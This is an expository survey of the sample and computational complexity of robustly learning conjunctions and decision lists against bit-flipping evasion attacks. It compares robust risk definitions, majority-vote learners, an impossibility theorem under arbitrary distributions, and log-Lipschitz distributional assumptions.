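# Sample and computational complexity of robustly learning conjunctions and decision lists

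## Conjunctions, decision lists and learning from examples

Robust learning is the branch of machine learning theory concerned with rules that must stay correct after someone tampers with their inputs. Here, an input is a string of n bits. A learning algorithm receives random strings with their correct labels, 0 or 1, and outputs a rule for labelling new strings. An attacker may then flip up to ρ bits of a new string before the rule labels it. The question is how many examples and how much computation the learner needs for its rule to be correct on the altered strings as well.

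Each bit answers a yes-or-no question about some object. In a spam filter, for example, bit i might record whether an email contains the i-th word of a fixed vocabulary, and the attacker is a spammer who adds or drops a few words. The set of all n-bit strings is {0,1}^n, and the Hamming distance between two strings is the number of positions at which they differ. An attacker with budget ρ can replace a string with any other within Hamming distance ρ. Even a small budget gives the attacker many choices, since with n = 1000 and ρ = 3 there are about 167 million strings within reach.

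Changes of this kind, made after training, are called evasion attacks. Gourdeau's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023), contrasts them with poisoning attacks, in which the adversary corrupts the training data. Evasion attacks leave the training data clean, but they still change how hard it is to learn even the simplest rules, as Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2021) proved for conjunctions in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*. Measuring this change requires knowing how hard these rules are to learn without an attacker.

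### The PAC model

The standard account of learning from examples goes back to *A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984). *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) sets out the form now usual. An unknown probability distribution D produces independent inputs, and an unknown rule c from a known class C labels them. The learner receives m labelled examples and outputs a hypothesis h, whose error is the probability that h(x) ≠ c(x) for a fresh input x from D. An algorithm PAC-learns C if, for every rule c in C, every distribution D and every ε and δ between 0 and 1, its hypothesis has error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The definition allows for error ε because rare inputs may never appear in the sample, and for failure probability δ because any random sample can be unrepresentative.

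This definition assumes the realizable setting, in which some rule in C labels every example correctly. The guarantee is distribution-free, meaning it holds for any D, provided that training and test inputs both come from D. An evasion attack violates this condition because an altered input need not look like anything D produces.

The definition separates sample complexity, the number m of examples, from computational complexity, the running time needed to turn them into a hypothesis. The two can differ greatly. Servedio points out that polynomially many examples suffice, in principle, to learn any Boolean circuit of polynomial size, because a brute-force search could find a circuit that fits the sample. Nobody knows how to do this search quickly in general.

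A learner is proper if its hypothesis always belongs to C, and improper if it may come from a larger class. The choice hardly affects the number of training examples needed, but it can determine whether a fast algorithm exists, as an example below shows.

### The rules and how they nest

A literal is a variable xᵢ or its negation ¬xᵢ. A conjunction is an AND of literals, so it outputs 1 exactly when all of them are true. For example, x₁ ∧ ¬x₄ outputs 1 on strings whose first bit is 1 and fourth bit is 0. A monotone conjunction contains no negated literals. There are 3ⁿ conjunctions over n variables, because each variable can appear plain, negated or not at all, and 2ⁿ of these are monotone.

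Rivest (1987), in *Learning Decision Lists*, introduced a richer kind of rule. A decision list is an ordered list of tests, each with an output attached, and the first test that is true decides. In a k-decision list every test is a conjunction of at most k literals. Take this 1-decision list:

if x₁, output 0; else if x₂, output 1; else if x₃, output 1; else output 0.

The decision list outputs 1 on 010 but 0 on 110, because the test on x₁ comes first and overrides the later tests when x₁ = 1. The list computes ¬x₁ ∧ (x₂ ∨ x₃), which is neither a conjunction nor a disjunction of literals.

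Any conjunction can be written as a 1-decision list. For example, x₁ ∧ ¬x₄ is the list that outputs 0 if ¬x₁, outputs 0 if x₄, and otherwise outputs 1. Every 1-decision list is also a halfspace, a rule that outputs 1 when a weighted sum of the inputs reaches a threshold. This is because each test can be given a weight so large that the later tests combined cannot outweigh it. The list that outputs 0 if x₁, outputs 1 if x₂, outputs 1 if x₃, and otherwise outputs 0 is the halfspace −8x₁ + 4x₂ + 2x₃ ≥ 1.

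The k-decision lists also include all k-CNF and k-DNF formulas. A k-CNF formula is an "and" of clauses, each an "or" of at most k literals, and a k-DNF formula is an "or" of terms, each an "and" of at most k literals. To turn a k-DNF formula into a k-decision list, Rivest makes each term a test with output 1 and sets the default output to 0. The negation of a k-CNF formula is a k-DNF formula, so a k-CNF formula can be converted by writing the list for its negation and swapping 0 and 1 in the outputs. For example, (x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (¬x₃ ∨ x₄) becomes "if ¬x₁ ∧ ¬x₂, output 0; else if x₃ ∧ ¬x₄, output 0; else output 1".

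Rivest also argued that k-decision lists contain functions that are in neither k-CNF nor k-DNF, but one step of the proof was wrong. *Research Note on Decision Lists* (Kohavi and Benson, 1993) gives a counterexample to that step and proves a stronger result. A 2-decision list can compute the function that equals x₁ unless all the other bits are 1, in which case it equals ¬x₁, but any CNF or DNF formula for this function must have a clause or term that mentions all n variables.

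An algorithm that learns a class also learns every class inside it, though perhaps improperly. Any lower bound on the number of examples needed to learn monotone conjunctions also applies to conjunctions, decision lists and halfspaces, because each of these classes contains the monotone conjunctions.

### Learning a conjunction by elimination

The standard algorithm for learning conjunctions starts with the conjunction of all 2n literals, which outputs 0 on every input. It ignores examples with label 0. For each example with label 1, it deletes every literal that is false on that example, since no literal in the true conjunction can be false there.

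Suppose n = 5 and the true rule is x₁ ∧ ¬x₄, which the learner does not know. Four examples arrive.

| Input | Label | Literals deleted | Hypothesis afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11001 | 1 | ¬x₁, ¬x₂, x₃, x₄, ¬x₅ | x₁ ∧ x₂ ∧ ¬x₃ ∧ ¬x₄ ∧ x₅ |
| 01001 | 0 | none | the same |
| 10001 | 1 | x₂ | x₁ ∧ ¬x₃ ∧ ¬x₄ ∧ x₅ |
| 11000 | 1 | x₅ | x₁ ∧ ¬x₃ ∧ ¬x₄ |

The first positive example always removes exactly half of the literals. After four examples, the remaining literals are those in the true rule plus a superfluous one, ¬x₃, which has not been removed because no positive example so far had a 1 in the third position.

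The hypothesis always keeps every literal of the true rule, because these literals are true on every positive example and the algorithm deletes only literals that are false on one. So whenever the hypothesis outputs 1, all the true literals hold and the correct label is also 1. It errs only by outputting 0 when the correct label is 1. In the example, it does so on four of the 32 possible inputs: 10100, 10101, 11100 and 11101. Valiant's definition of learning requires errors to be one-sided in this way, so a hypothesis may miss a few positive inputs but must never accept a negative one.

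A superfluous literal adds little to the standard error if D seldom produces inputs on which the literal makes the hypothesis wrong. If D never produces an input with a 1 in third place, ¬x₃ stays in the hypothesis and causes no error. But an attacker who flips the third bit of 11001 gets 11101, on which the hypothesis is wrong.

Valiant presented this procedure more generally, as a way to learn k-CNF formulas. It starts with all clauses of at most k literals and deletes each one that is false on a positive example. The initial set has fewer than (2n)^(k+1) clauses, so the running time remains polynomial for fixed k.

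The standard example of the benefit of improper learning is 3-term DNF, the class of formulas that are an "or" of three conjunctions of any length. Gourdeau notes that no efficient algorithm can learn this class properly unless RP = NP, an equality between two complexity classes that most researchers think is false. But multiplying out turns every 3-term DNF formula into a 3-CNF formula, just as (a ∧ b) ∨ (d ∧ e) becomes (a ∨ d) ∧ (a ∨ e) ∧ (b ∨ d) ∧ (b ∨ e). The elimination learner for 3-CNF can therefore learn 3-term DNF efficiently, as long as it is allowed to output a 3-CNF formula.

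### Learning a decision list greedily

Elimination does not work for decision lists because a literal can matter in one part of the list and be irrelevant elsewhere. Rivest's algorithm instead builds the list from the top. It looks for a test that at least one remaining example passes and for which all the remaining examples that pass have the same label. It appends that test to the list with that label as output, discards the examples that pass it, and repeats until none are left.

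The 1-decision list from before labels the examples 100, 110 and 000 with 0, and 010 and 001 with 1. The literal x₁ is true on 100 and 110, which both have label 0, so the algorithm's first item is "if x₁, output 0". Of the three examples left, only 010 satisfies x₂, which gives "if x₂, output 1". Then 001 gives "if x₃, output 1", and 000 gets the default output 0. The algorithm recovers the true list here, but in general it may find a different list that fits the sample equally well.

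While examples remain, the algorithm can always find a usable test. One such test is the first in the true list that any remaining example satisfies. Every remaining example that passes this test has failed all the earlier ones, so the true list gives them all the same label. The algorithm can pick usable tests in any order, because removing examples never makes the rest harder to fit. For k-decision lists, the algorithm searches all conjunctions of at most k literals, of which there are on the order of nᵏ.

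### How many examples this takes

Both algorithms output a hypothesis from the class that agrees with every training example. For a finite class that alone guarantees learning once the sample is large enough, and the proof takes a few lines. Fix one bad rule, with error above ε. It agrees with a single random example with probability less than 1 − ε, and with m independent ones with probability less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). The class contains at most |C| bad rules, so the chance that any of them survives all m examples is at most |C|·e^(−εm). This is no more than δ when

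m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|C| + ln(1/δ)).

Rivest takes the argument from earlier work by Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth. For monotone conjunctions |C| = 2ⁿ, so ln|C| is about 0.69n and the sample size grows in proportion to n/ε. With n = 1000, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 10 × (693 + 4.6), or about 7,000 examples. Allowing negated literals raises it to about 11,000, while cutting δ from 0.01 to 0.000001 adds only 92. The elimination learner then makes one pass through the sample and checks at most 1,000 literals per example, or about seven million checks for the monotone case. A brute-force search would have 2^1000 monotone conjunctions to try.

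Valiant's proof used a different argument. As long as the hypothesis has error above ε, each new example has a chance above ε of deleting at least one literal, and the number of literals is limited. For 1,000 monotone variables and ε = δ = 0.1, this argument gives a bound of about 20,000 examples, while the counting bound gives about 7,000. Both bounds grow at the same rate with n/ε.

No algorithm can improve on that growth. Gourdeau cites a theorem that any PAC learner needs at least a constant times (VC dimension)/ε examples, where the VC dimension of a class is the size of the largest set of inputs that rules in the class can label in every possible way. Monotone conjunctions have VC dimension at least n because they can label the n strings that contain exactly one 0 in every possible way. For any subset of these strings, the conjunction of the variables at which its strings have their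 zeros labels the subset 0 and the rest 1. The class of all conjunctions, including those with negated variables, also has VC dimension n.

For richer classes the counting bound grows quickly. With n = 1000 there are two million clauses of at most two literals, and at the same ε and δ the bound for 2-CNF formulas is roughly 14 million examples. For k-decision lists Rivest counts at most about 3^N·N! lists, where N is the number of available tests, since each test may be absent or have output 0 or 1, and the tests may come in any order. The logarithm of that number is of order nᵏ log n, which is polynomial in n for fixed k. For 1-decision lists over 1,000 variables the bound is about 154,000 examples. The counting bound certainly overstates how the number of examples needed grows with n, because 1-decision lists are halfspaces, which have VC dimension n + 1, and the corresponding upper bound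 is of order (n/ε) log(1/ε), without the factor log n.

Restricting the class to short conjunctions reduces the number of examples needed. If the true rule is a monotone conjunction of at most 10 of the 1,000 variables, the class has only about 2.7 × 10²³ members, and fewer than 600 examples are enough for any algorithm that finds a conjunction in this class that fits them. Finding the shortest conjunction that fits a sample is NP-hard in general, so this saving in examples requires more computation. Kearns and Vazirani's textbook chapter *Occam's Razor* (1994) describes a compromise. The learner first runs elimination, then builds a new conjunction from the surviving literals. At each step it adds the literal that rules out the most remaining negative examples, and it stops when only a small fraction remain. The number of examples this needs grows with the length of the true rule and only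 logarithmically with n. However, the shorter hypothesis may leave out literals of the true rule, so it can wrongly accept negative examples as well as wrongly reject positive ones.

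## Choosing what counts as an error under attack

In the worked example above, the true rule was x₁ ∧ ¬x₄, but the elimination learner arrived at x₁ ∧ ¬x₃ ∧ ¬x₄. An attacker could cause a mistake by flipping the third bit of 11001, whose correct label is 1. Flipping the first bit instead gives 01001, where the hypothesis also outputs 0. Whether this is a mistake depends on the correct label of 01001. If the true rule determines the label, the hypothesis is correct, because x₁ is now false and the true rule outputs 0 too. But if the attacker has only disguised an object that still deserves the label 1, the hypothesis is wrong.

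### Two definitions of robust risk

Let c be the true rule, h the hypothesis, and B(x) the set of strings within Hamming distance ρ of x, including x itself. The exact-in-the-ball risk is the probability, over a random x from D, that the attacker can reach a string on which h disagrees with the true rule:

Exact(h, c) = Pr[h(z) ≠ c(z) for some z in B(x)].

The constant-in-the-ball risk is the probability that the attacker can reach a string on which the output of h differs from the true label of the original input:

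Constant(h, c) = Pr[h(z) ≠ c(x) for some z in B(x)].

Both equal the ordinary error when ρ = 0. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, call them the error-region risk and the corrupted-instance risk. They also describe a third measure, prediction change, which is the probability that the attacker can make h(z) differ from h(x). It doesn't depend on the true labels, so a rule that always outputs 0 has zero risk under this measure.

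The flip from 11001 to 01001 is an error only under the constant version, but other inputs are errors only under the exact version. For example, the true label of 01101 is 0, and the hypothesis outputs 0 there and on all five strings one flip away, so 01101 is safe under the constant version. One of those five strings, 11101, has true label 1, so 01101 is an error under the exact version.

Averaged over uniformly random inputs, the two risks can rank rules in opposite orders. These are the values for the example at ρ = 1:

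| Rule | Ordinary error | Exact-in-the-ball risk | Constant-in-the-ball risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ ∧ ¬x₄ (the true rule) | 0 | 0 | 3/4 |
| x₁ ∧ ¬x₃ ∧ ¬x₄ | 1/8 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| always 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 |

The two measures can differ only on inputs near the boundary of the true rule. If c is constant on B(x), the two conditions coincide, because c(z) = c(x) for every z the attacker can reach. So the risks differ by at most the probability that a random input lies within ρ flips of a string with a different true label. This probability, the boundary volume, also matters for continuous inputs. Diochnos and colleagues call the case where it is zero "truth proximity".

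### The constant version applied to conjunctions and decision lists

The boundary volume is also the constant-in-the-ball risk of the true rule against itself, which is often large for the classes studied here. Suppose the true rule is a conjunction of k variables, the inputs are uniform and ρ = 1. One flip changes the output if all k variables are 1 or exactly one is 0. This is true for k + 1 of the 2ᵏ settings of these variables, so the risk is (k + 1)/2ᵏ. The rule that always outputs 0 fails only on the positive inputs, which have probability 1/2ᵏ. For k = 3, the true rule has risk 0.5, while the constant rule has risk 0.125.

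Decision lists have the same problem. The list from the previous section, which computes ¬x₁ ∧ (x₂ ∨ x₃), has risk 7/8 against itself, since one flip changes its output on every three-bit string except 100. Always outputting 0 has risk 3/8. Parity functions are the extreme case. A parity function outputs 1 when an odd number of the variables in some fixed set are 1. As Gourdeau and colleagues note, any flip within the set changes the label, so a parity function has risk 1 against itself under every distribution, while always outputting 0 or always outputting 1 has risk 1/2 under uniform inputs.

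This also holds when inputs are not uniform. Consider any 1-decision list, and let v be the output attached to its first test. The test is a single literal, so the attacker can make it true with at most one flip and force the output v. The list therefore fails on every input whose label is not v, while the rule that always outputs v fails only on those inputs. So for any distribution and any budget of at least 1, some constant rule does at least as well as any given 1-decision list, and conjunctions are a special case. The same holds for k-decision lists once the budget reaches k. If a learner must output a conjunction or a 1-decision list, it can do no better on constant-in-the-ball risk than always predicting the more common label.

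The constant version can also make a poor hypothesis look good. Suppose there are 100 variables, the true rule is the "and" of five of them, and the sample contains no positive examples, so the elimination learner for monotone conjunctions keeps all 100 variables. With uniform inputs and a budget of 6, this hypothesis has a constant-in-the-ball risk of about 3%, because it fails on the positive inputs (one in 32) and almost nowhere else. Its exact-in-the-ball risk is 1, because from any input the attacker can set the five relevant variables to 1 and, if all the others are 1, set one of those to 0. The true label is then 1 and the hypothesis outputs 0.

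Diochnos and colleagues proved in general that, for two different monotone conjunctions under uniform inputs, the exact-in-the-ball risk reaches 1 as soon as the budget exceeds the length of the shorter conjunction, while the constant-in-the-ball risk reaches 1 only when the budget equals the length of the hypothesis. They therefore argue that the exact version should be the default.

### Inputs with a margin

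The constant version works best when the attacker's changes cannot alter the correct answer. An email that sells fake watches is still spam after its sender removes two telltale words, so a filter that lets it through has made an error, regardless of what a formula over words would output on the altered text.

A rule can have zero constant-in-the-ball risk only if every positive input is at least 2ρ + 1 flips from every negative input. Otherwise, some string would be within ρ flips of both a positive and a negative input, and any output on that string would be wrong for one of them. Uniform inputs violate this condition for any ρ ≥ 1, unless all labels are equal.

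One case that satisfies it has ten fixed literals and a budget of 2. Every positive input satisfies all ten literals, and every negative input satisfies at most five. After two flips, a positive input still satisfies at least eight and a negative input satisfies at most seven, so the rule "output 1 if at least eight of the ten are true" has zero constant-in-the-ball risk. Every non-constant conjunction fails on every positive input, because it either already outputs 0 there or can be made to output 0 by flipping any literal it contains. If half of the inputs are positive, no conjunction has risk below 1/2.

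Under the exact version, the conclusion reverses if the true rule is the conjunction of all ten literals. That conjunction has zero risk, while the eight-out-of-ten rule fails on every positive input, because after one flip nine literals are true, the true label is 0, and the rule outputs 1. The eight-out-of-ten rule is preferable when the literals are signs of spam, but dangerous when they are checklist items that must all hold before a machine may start.

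### Robust learning by majority vote

The eight-out-of-ten rule is a majority vote of conjunctions, though it is not itself a conjunction. Each of the ten single-literal conjunctions gets one vote, and the conjunction that always outputs 0 gets five. A majority of the fifteen votes is eight, so the vote outputs 1 exactly when at least eight literals are true. The main positive result for the constant version uses this kind of voting.

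Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, allow any set U(x) of possible changes in place of the ball, provided the learner knows U. In their realizable setting, some rule in the class has zero constant-in-the-ball risk, which is a stronger assumption than that the class contains the true rule. In the margin example, halfspaces satisfy this assumption, because "at least eight of ten" is a halfspace, but conjunctions do not. They proved that every class of finite VC dimension is robustly learnable for any distribution and any U. They also proved that for some classes the learner has to be improper, even though the class contains a zero-risk rule.

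Their counterexample has VC dimension at most 1. It uses 3m inputs whose sets of possible changes do not overlap. Every rule in the class outputs 1 on all of these inputs, but each rule is weak at m of them, meaning that it outputs 0 on one altered version. No two rules output 0 on the same string, which keeps the VC dimension at most 1. The distribution is uniform over the 2m inputs at which one rule is not weak, so that rule has zero risk. After m examples the learner has seen at most m of these inputs, all labelled 1, and cannot tell which others can occur. Any rule it picks from the class is weak at m inputs, and for some choice of the distribution its risk exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. Joining such classes for every m gives one class that no proper learner can learn from any number of examples. The rule that always outputs 1 has zero risk on all of these distributions, but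 it is not in the class.

The improper learner of Montasser and colleagues first adds to the sample every string that the attacker could make from a training input, with that input's label. It then runs a boosting algorithm, which fits rules one after another and gives more weight to the points that earlier rules got wrong. This produces rules from the class whose majority vote is right on the whole enlarged sample. Their bound on the number of examples could be exponential in the VC dimension d.

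Two papers from 2026 removed this overhead. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, fits rules to random resamples of the data, minimising the robust error on each, and outputs their majority vote. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, use random subsets that keep each example with probability 1/2. Both obtain a bound of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε examples for any U, which matches ordinary PAC learning. For halfspaces over 1,000 bits, where d = 1,001, an attacker who can change up to 50 bits increases the number of examples needed by at most a constant factor, as long as some halfspace has zero constant-in-the-ball risk.

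Hanneke and Shaeiri's proof uses the fact that a rule fitted robustly to a subset of the data is right on every altered version of every example in that subset. So if a rule errs on altered versions of r particular examples, its subset must have omitted all r of them, which only a fraction 2⁻ʳ of subsets do. But a class of VC dimension d can produce only a limited number of different error patterns, so a pattern with many errors would have to occur more often than this fraction allows. There are therefore at most 60d training examples on which a vote trained on all the others fails.

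None of these proofs works for the exact version, because each relies on giving an altered string the label of the original. If the true rule is x₁ ∧ ¬x₄, inflating the example 11001 at ρ = 1 adds 01001 and 11011 to the sample with label 1, though their true label is 0. Gourdeau points out that the learner would need knowledge from outside the sample to inflate it correctly.

### The price of the exact version

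The exact version assumes a true rule that gives a definite label to every string the attacker can reach, including strings that D never produces. This is a strong assumption for some kinds of input. *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment by Baum and Lang in which a learning algorithm generated handwritten characters for people to label, and people often found them meaningless. The constant version needs only the label of the original input, so it still makes sense in the agnostic setting, where no rule labels every example correctly.

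Labelled examples alone also do not determine the exact loss, even on the training data. Both x₁ ∧ ¬x₄ and x₁ ∧ ¬x₃ ∧ ¬x₄ fit the four examples in the elimination table, but they disagree on 11101, which is not among those examples. The learner needs the true label of 11101 to tell whether its hypothesis has an exact-in-the-ball error at 11001. For the constant version, it needs only the label of 11001 and its hypothesis's outputs on the six strings in the ball, though for larger budgets searching the ball becomes a computational problem in its own right. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) prefers the constant version because it does not require true labels for unseen points.

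One way around the difficulty is to prove, for a particular class and family of distributions, that a small ordinary error implies a small exact-in-the-ball risk, so the learner never has to measure the robust risk. The other is to let the learner ask for information about strings near its examples.

Some authors have looked for a measure between the two. Diochnos and colleagues mention a hybrid in which an altered string z counts as an error only if h(z) differs from both c(z) and c(x). With two labels, this means the attacker must make the hypothesis wrong without changing the true label. *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021) proposes an adaptive loss, under which a rule must keep its label constant around x only as far as the best possible predictor does. Neither measure penalises the true rule for changing its output where it should. The hybrid depends on the true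 rule and the adaptive loss on the best predictor, so a learner cannot compute them directly from its sample either.

### Which measure to use

The choice depends on whether a change within the budget can alter the correct answer. Gourdeau illustrates this with two standard image collections. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs of objects and animals. A boat stays a boat under small changes and looks nothing like a dog, so the constant version is reasonable. MNIST contains handwritten digits. A few strokes turn some of the 3s into 8s, and one of the digits shown could be a 1 or a 7. Requiring a constant label around such an image would mean requiring a wrong answer for some nearby image. The exact version fits better when much of the probability lies near the boundary of the true rule.

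For a conjunction under uniform inputs, the boundary volume roughly indicates how much the choice of risk matters. The conjunction changes its output within ρ flips if at most ρ of its k variables are 0. With k = 20 and ρ = 2, the boundary volume is 0.02%, and the two risks of any hypothesis are almost the same. With ρ = 10, it is 59%, and the risks can be far apart.

Gourdeau and colleagues chose the exact version for their work on bit strings, partly because others had studied it much less. They add in their 2019 paper that the attacker's power should come from changes that make the hypothesis and the true rule differ. The results on bit inputs that follow use the exact-in-the-ball risk unless they name another. An algorithm efficiently ρ-robustly learns a class under a given family of distributions if, for every rule c in the class and every distribution in the family, it can use a number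 of examples polynomial in n, 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of c to output, with probability above 1 − δ, a hypothesis with exact-in-the-ball risk below ε. The hypothesis may lie outside the class, and the budget ρ may grow with n.

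## Choosing a distribution under which robust learning is possible

Under the exact-in-the-ball risk, no learner can match the distribution-free guarantee of ordinary PAC learning, even when the true rule is a single variable and the attacker may flip only one bit.

### Two variables that always agree

Gourdeau and colleagues gave a simple example in 2019. Let c₁ be the rule that outputs x₁ and c₂ the rule that outputs x₂. Suppose D only produces strings with x₁ = x₂, and the other bits are independent fair coin flips. The two rules agree on every string D produces, so no sample of any size can distinguish them, and a learner that outputs either one has zero ordinary error.

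An attacker can flip the first bit of any input to get a string on which the two rules disagree, so at ρ = 1 a learner that picks the wrong rule has risk 1, the worst possible. The elimination learner fails whichever rule is true. No positive example has x₁ or x₂ equal to 0, so the learner keeps both variables and outputs x₁ ∧ x₂ once it has deleted the rest. If the true rule is x₁, this hypothesis is wrong on strings with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, which the attacker can reach from any input with one flip.

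A hypothesis from outside the class can divide the risk between c₁ and c₂ but cannot reduce the total. For example, the rule that outputs x₁ when x₃ = 0 and x₂ when x₃ = 1 has risk exactly 1/2 against both.

A spam filter can have the same problem. If two words always occur together in the training emails, the filter can't learn which of them matters, and a spammer can drop just one.

### The two-candidate method

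The example rests on an inequality that holds for any rules c₁, c₂ and h, any distribution and any budget. Writing R for the exact-in-the-ball risk,

R(c₁, c₂) ≤ R(h, c₁) + R(h, c₂).

To prove it, let x be an input from which the attacker can reach a string z with c₁(z) ≠ c₂(z). Then h(z) differs from c₁(z) or c₂(z), so x counts as an error of h against at least one of the two rules. Every input that contributes to the left side therefore also contributes to the right side.

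This gives a general way to prove that robust learning is impossible. Suppose we choose two rules c₁ and c₂ from the class and toss a fair coin to decide which is true. Let p be the probability that both rules give the whole sample the same labels, and let r = R(c₁, c₂). When the labels coincide, the learner's hypothesis h does not depend on which rule is true, so its average risk over the two possibilities is ½(R(h, c₁) + R(h, c₂)), which is at least r/2. The expected risk is therefore at least pr/2 on average over the coin toss, and so also for at least one of the two rules. In the example above, p = r = 1, so the bound is 1/2.

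The same method gives a much weaker bound for ordinary error. If two rules differ on a fraction e of inputs, then m examples fail to separate them with probability (1 − e)^m, and the bound becomes e(1 − e)^m/2, which is at most 0.19/m for any e. Rules that are hard to tell apart on a sample also agree on nearly all new inputs from the same distribution. With an attacker, the error can still be large, because r can be close to 1 when e is close to 0.

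### The impossibility theorem

A class is trivial if, for each n, it contains either a single rule or a rule and its negation, so one labelled example is enough to identify the true rule. Gourdeau and colleagues proved that trivial classes are the only ones a learner can efficiently robustly learn under all distributions, even when ρ = 1.

Every non-trivial class contains two rules that agree on some strings and disagree on others. If the class has only two rules, this follows from the definition. If it has three or more, at least two of them agree on any given string, because there are only two labels. Those two are different rules, so they disagree on some other string.

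Suppose we change a string on which the two rules agree, one bit at a time, into a string on which they disagree. Let z be the string just before the rules first disagree. The rules agree on z, but flipping one bit of z makes them disagree. In the elimination example, 11001 was such a string for the true rule and the learner's hypothesis.

If D always produces z, the proof is complete, because every example is a copy of z, both rules fit the sample, and p = r = 1. More data cannot help, and Gourdeau notes that this holds for every non-trivial class. But a distribution with only one possible input is hardly a fair test of a learner. The published proof uses a distribution that gives every string a positive probability.

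Let I be the set of variables that affect at least one of the two rules. Each bit in I independently takes the same value as in z with probability 1 − η, for some tiny η, and each remaining bit is a fair coin flip. If an input matches z on I, both rules give it the same label, and flipping one bit still makes them disagree. A random input matches z on I with probability (1 − η)^|I|, so r is at least (1 − η)^|I| and p is at least (1 − η)^(m|I|).

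With n = 1000, a million examples and η = 10⁻¹⁰, p is at least 0.90 and r is at least 0.9999999, even if all 1,000 variables are in I. The learner's expected risk on one of the two rules is therefore at least 0.45. Robust learning with ε = δ = 0.2 implies an expected risk below 0.4 on every rule, so no learner can succeed with a million examples under all distributions. A learner has to choose its sample size without knowing the distribution, so if it draws more examples, the same argument applies with a smaller η.

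In this construction the bits are independent and every string can occur, so neither property is enough to make robust learning possible. The learner fails because some bits almost always take the same value in the data, but the attacker can change them.

Unlimited computing power does not help either, because the argument assumes only that the hypothesis is a function of the sample. Gourdeau and colleagues also require each of the learner's operations to be computable, but the proof does not use this condition.

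The theorem does not carry over to the constant-in-the-ball risk, for which Hanneke and Shaeiri prove a guarantee under every distribution. Their result extends to the agnostic setting, where on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε² examples bring the learner's risk within ε of that of the best rule in a class of VC dimension d. In the two-variable example, however, both rules have constant-in-the-ball risk 1, because each changes its output when the attacker flips its variable, so any learner meets this guarantee. Under the exact-in-the-ball risk, the learner is compared with the true rule, which has zero risk.

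A learner can get around the theorem by querying strings near its examples. Without such queries, it needs a restriction on the distribution. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks*, call distributional assumptions essential in the adversarial setting.

### Log-Lipschitz distributions

For α ≥ 1, a distribution D is α-log-Lipschitz if D(x) ≤ αD(x′) for all strings x and x′ that differ in exactly one bit. The name comes from an equivalent condition, |log D(x) − log D(x′)| ≤ log α. Awasthi, Feldman and Kanade (2018), in *Learning using Local Membership Queries*, call these distributions locally α-smooth. Their intuition is that a string's frequency reflects how natural it is, so nearby strings should not have vastly different frequencies.

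Flipping d bits changes an input's probability by a factor of at most α^d. With α = 3, ten flips change it by a factor of at most 59,049. If the attacker's budget is on the order of log n, the factor is polynomial in n, so the attacker can make an input at most polynomially rarer.

The table gives the smallest value of α for a few distributions.

| Distribution | Smallest α |
|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 |
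| Independent bits, each equal to 1 with probability 3/4 | 3 |
| x₂ copies x₁ with probability 0.9, otherwise uniform | 9 |
| x₂ copies x₁ with probability 0.99, otherwise uniform | 99 |
| Independent bits, one of which is 1 in only one input in 10,000 | 9,999 |
| x₂ always equals x₁ | none |

For independent bits, the condition requires each bit to be 1 with probability between 1/(1 + α) and α/(1 + α). The bits can also be correlated, because a mixture of α-smooth distributions is α-smooth, as Awasthi and colleagues point out. For example, suppose half of all emails are spam, and each of 20 suspicious words appears independently with probability 3/4 in spam and 1/4 in other emails. Across all emails, seeing one of these words makes the others more likely, but the distribution is still 3-smooth.

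The positive results for log-Lipschitz distributions depend on one property, that every bit takes each of its two values with probability at least 1/(1 + α). This property holds because each string with xᵢ = 1 is at most α times as likely as the string obtained by flipping bit i. Summing over all strings with xᵢ = 1 gives Pr[xᵢ = 1] ≤ α·Pr[xᵢ = 0]. Since the two probabilities sum to 1, Pr[xᵢ = 0] is at least 1/(1 + α). Exchanging 0 and 1 in this argument gives the same bound for Pr[xᵢ = 1].

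The bound also holds conditionally on the values of any other bits, because the two strings in a pair differ only in bit i and so satisfy the same conditions on the other bits. Applying the bound to one bit at a time shows that any k bits take any given pattern with probability at least (1 + α)^(−k) and at most (α/(1 + α))^k. With α = 3, a conjunction of five literals is true with probability at least 1/1,024 and at most 24%.

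For the rules x₁ and x₂, any example in which the two bits differ shows which rule is true. Whatever the value of x₁, x₂ takes the opposite value with probability at least 1/(1 + α). With α = 3, the chance that the bits agree in all m examples is at most (3/4)^m, which is below 1% for m = 17. With α = 9, the learner needs 44 examples for the same confidence. To separate x₁ from all 999 other variables at once, the learner must rule out 999 such failures, and 41 examples are enough when α = 3. The learner then knows the rule exactly, so an attacker cannot make it err at any budget.

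### What the assumption rules out

A log-Lipschitz distribution must give every string a positive probability, which excludes many common ways of encoding data. For example, if three bits record whether a car is red, green or blue, exactly one of them is 1, so the string 110 never occurs and the distribution is not log-Lipschitz for any α. Duplicated features are excluded for the same reason. Features that are strongly but not perfectly correlated are allowed, but they require a large α.

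Gourdeau defends the restriction by arguing that some dependence between features is realistic, as with a person's height and weight, but too much dependence makes robustness itself hard to define. If a feature is entered twice, a string in which the two copies differ does not describe a meaningful object, and it would be unfair to demand a correct answer there. This is convincing for duplicates and for the car's colour, where the missing strings are impossible. In those cases, it is better to merge the redundant bits or to forbid the attacker from producing impossible strings.

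The defence is weaker when the missing strings are possible but have not occurred yet. A spammer can use only one of two words that have always appeared together, and the resulting email is as meaningful as any other. An attacker would look for this kind of input, but the assumption rules it out by supposing that the training data already contain enough similar cases.

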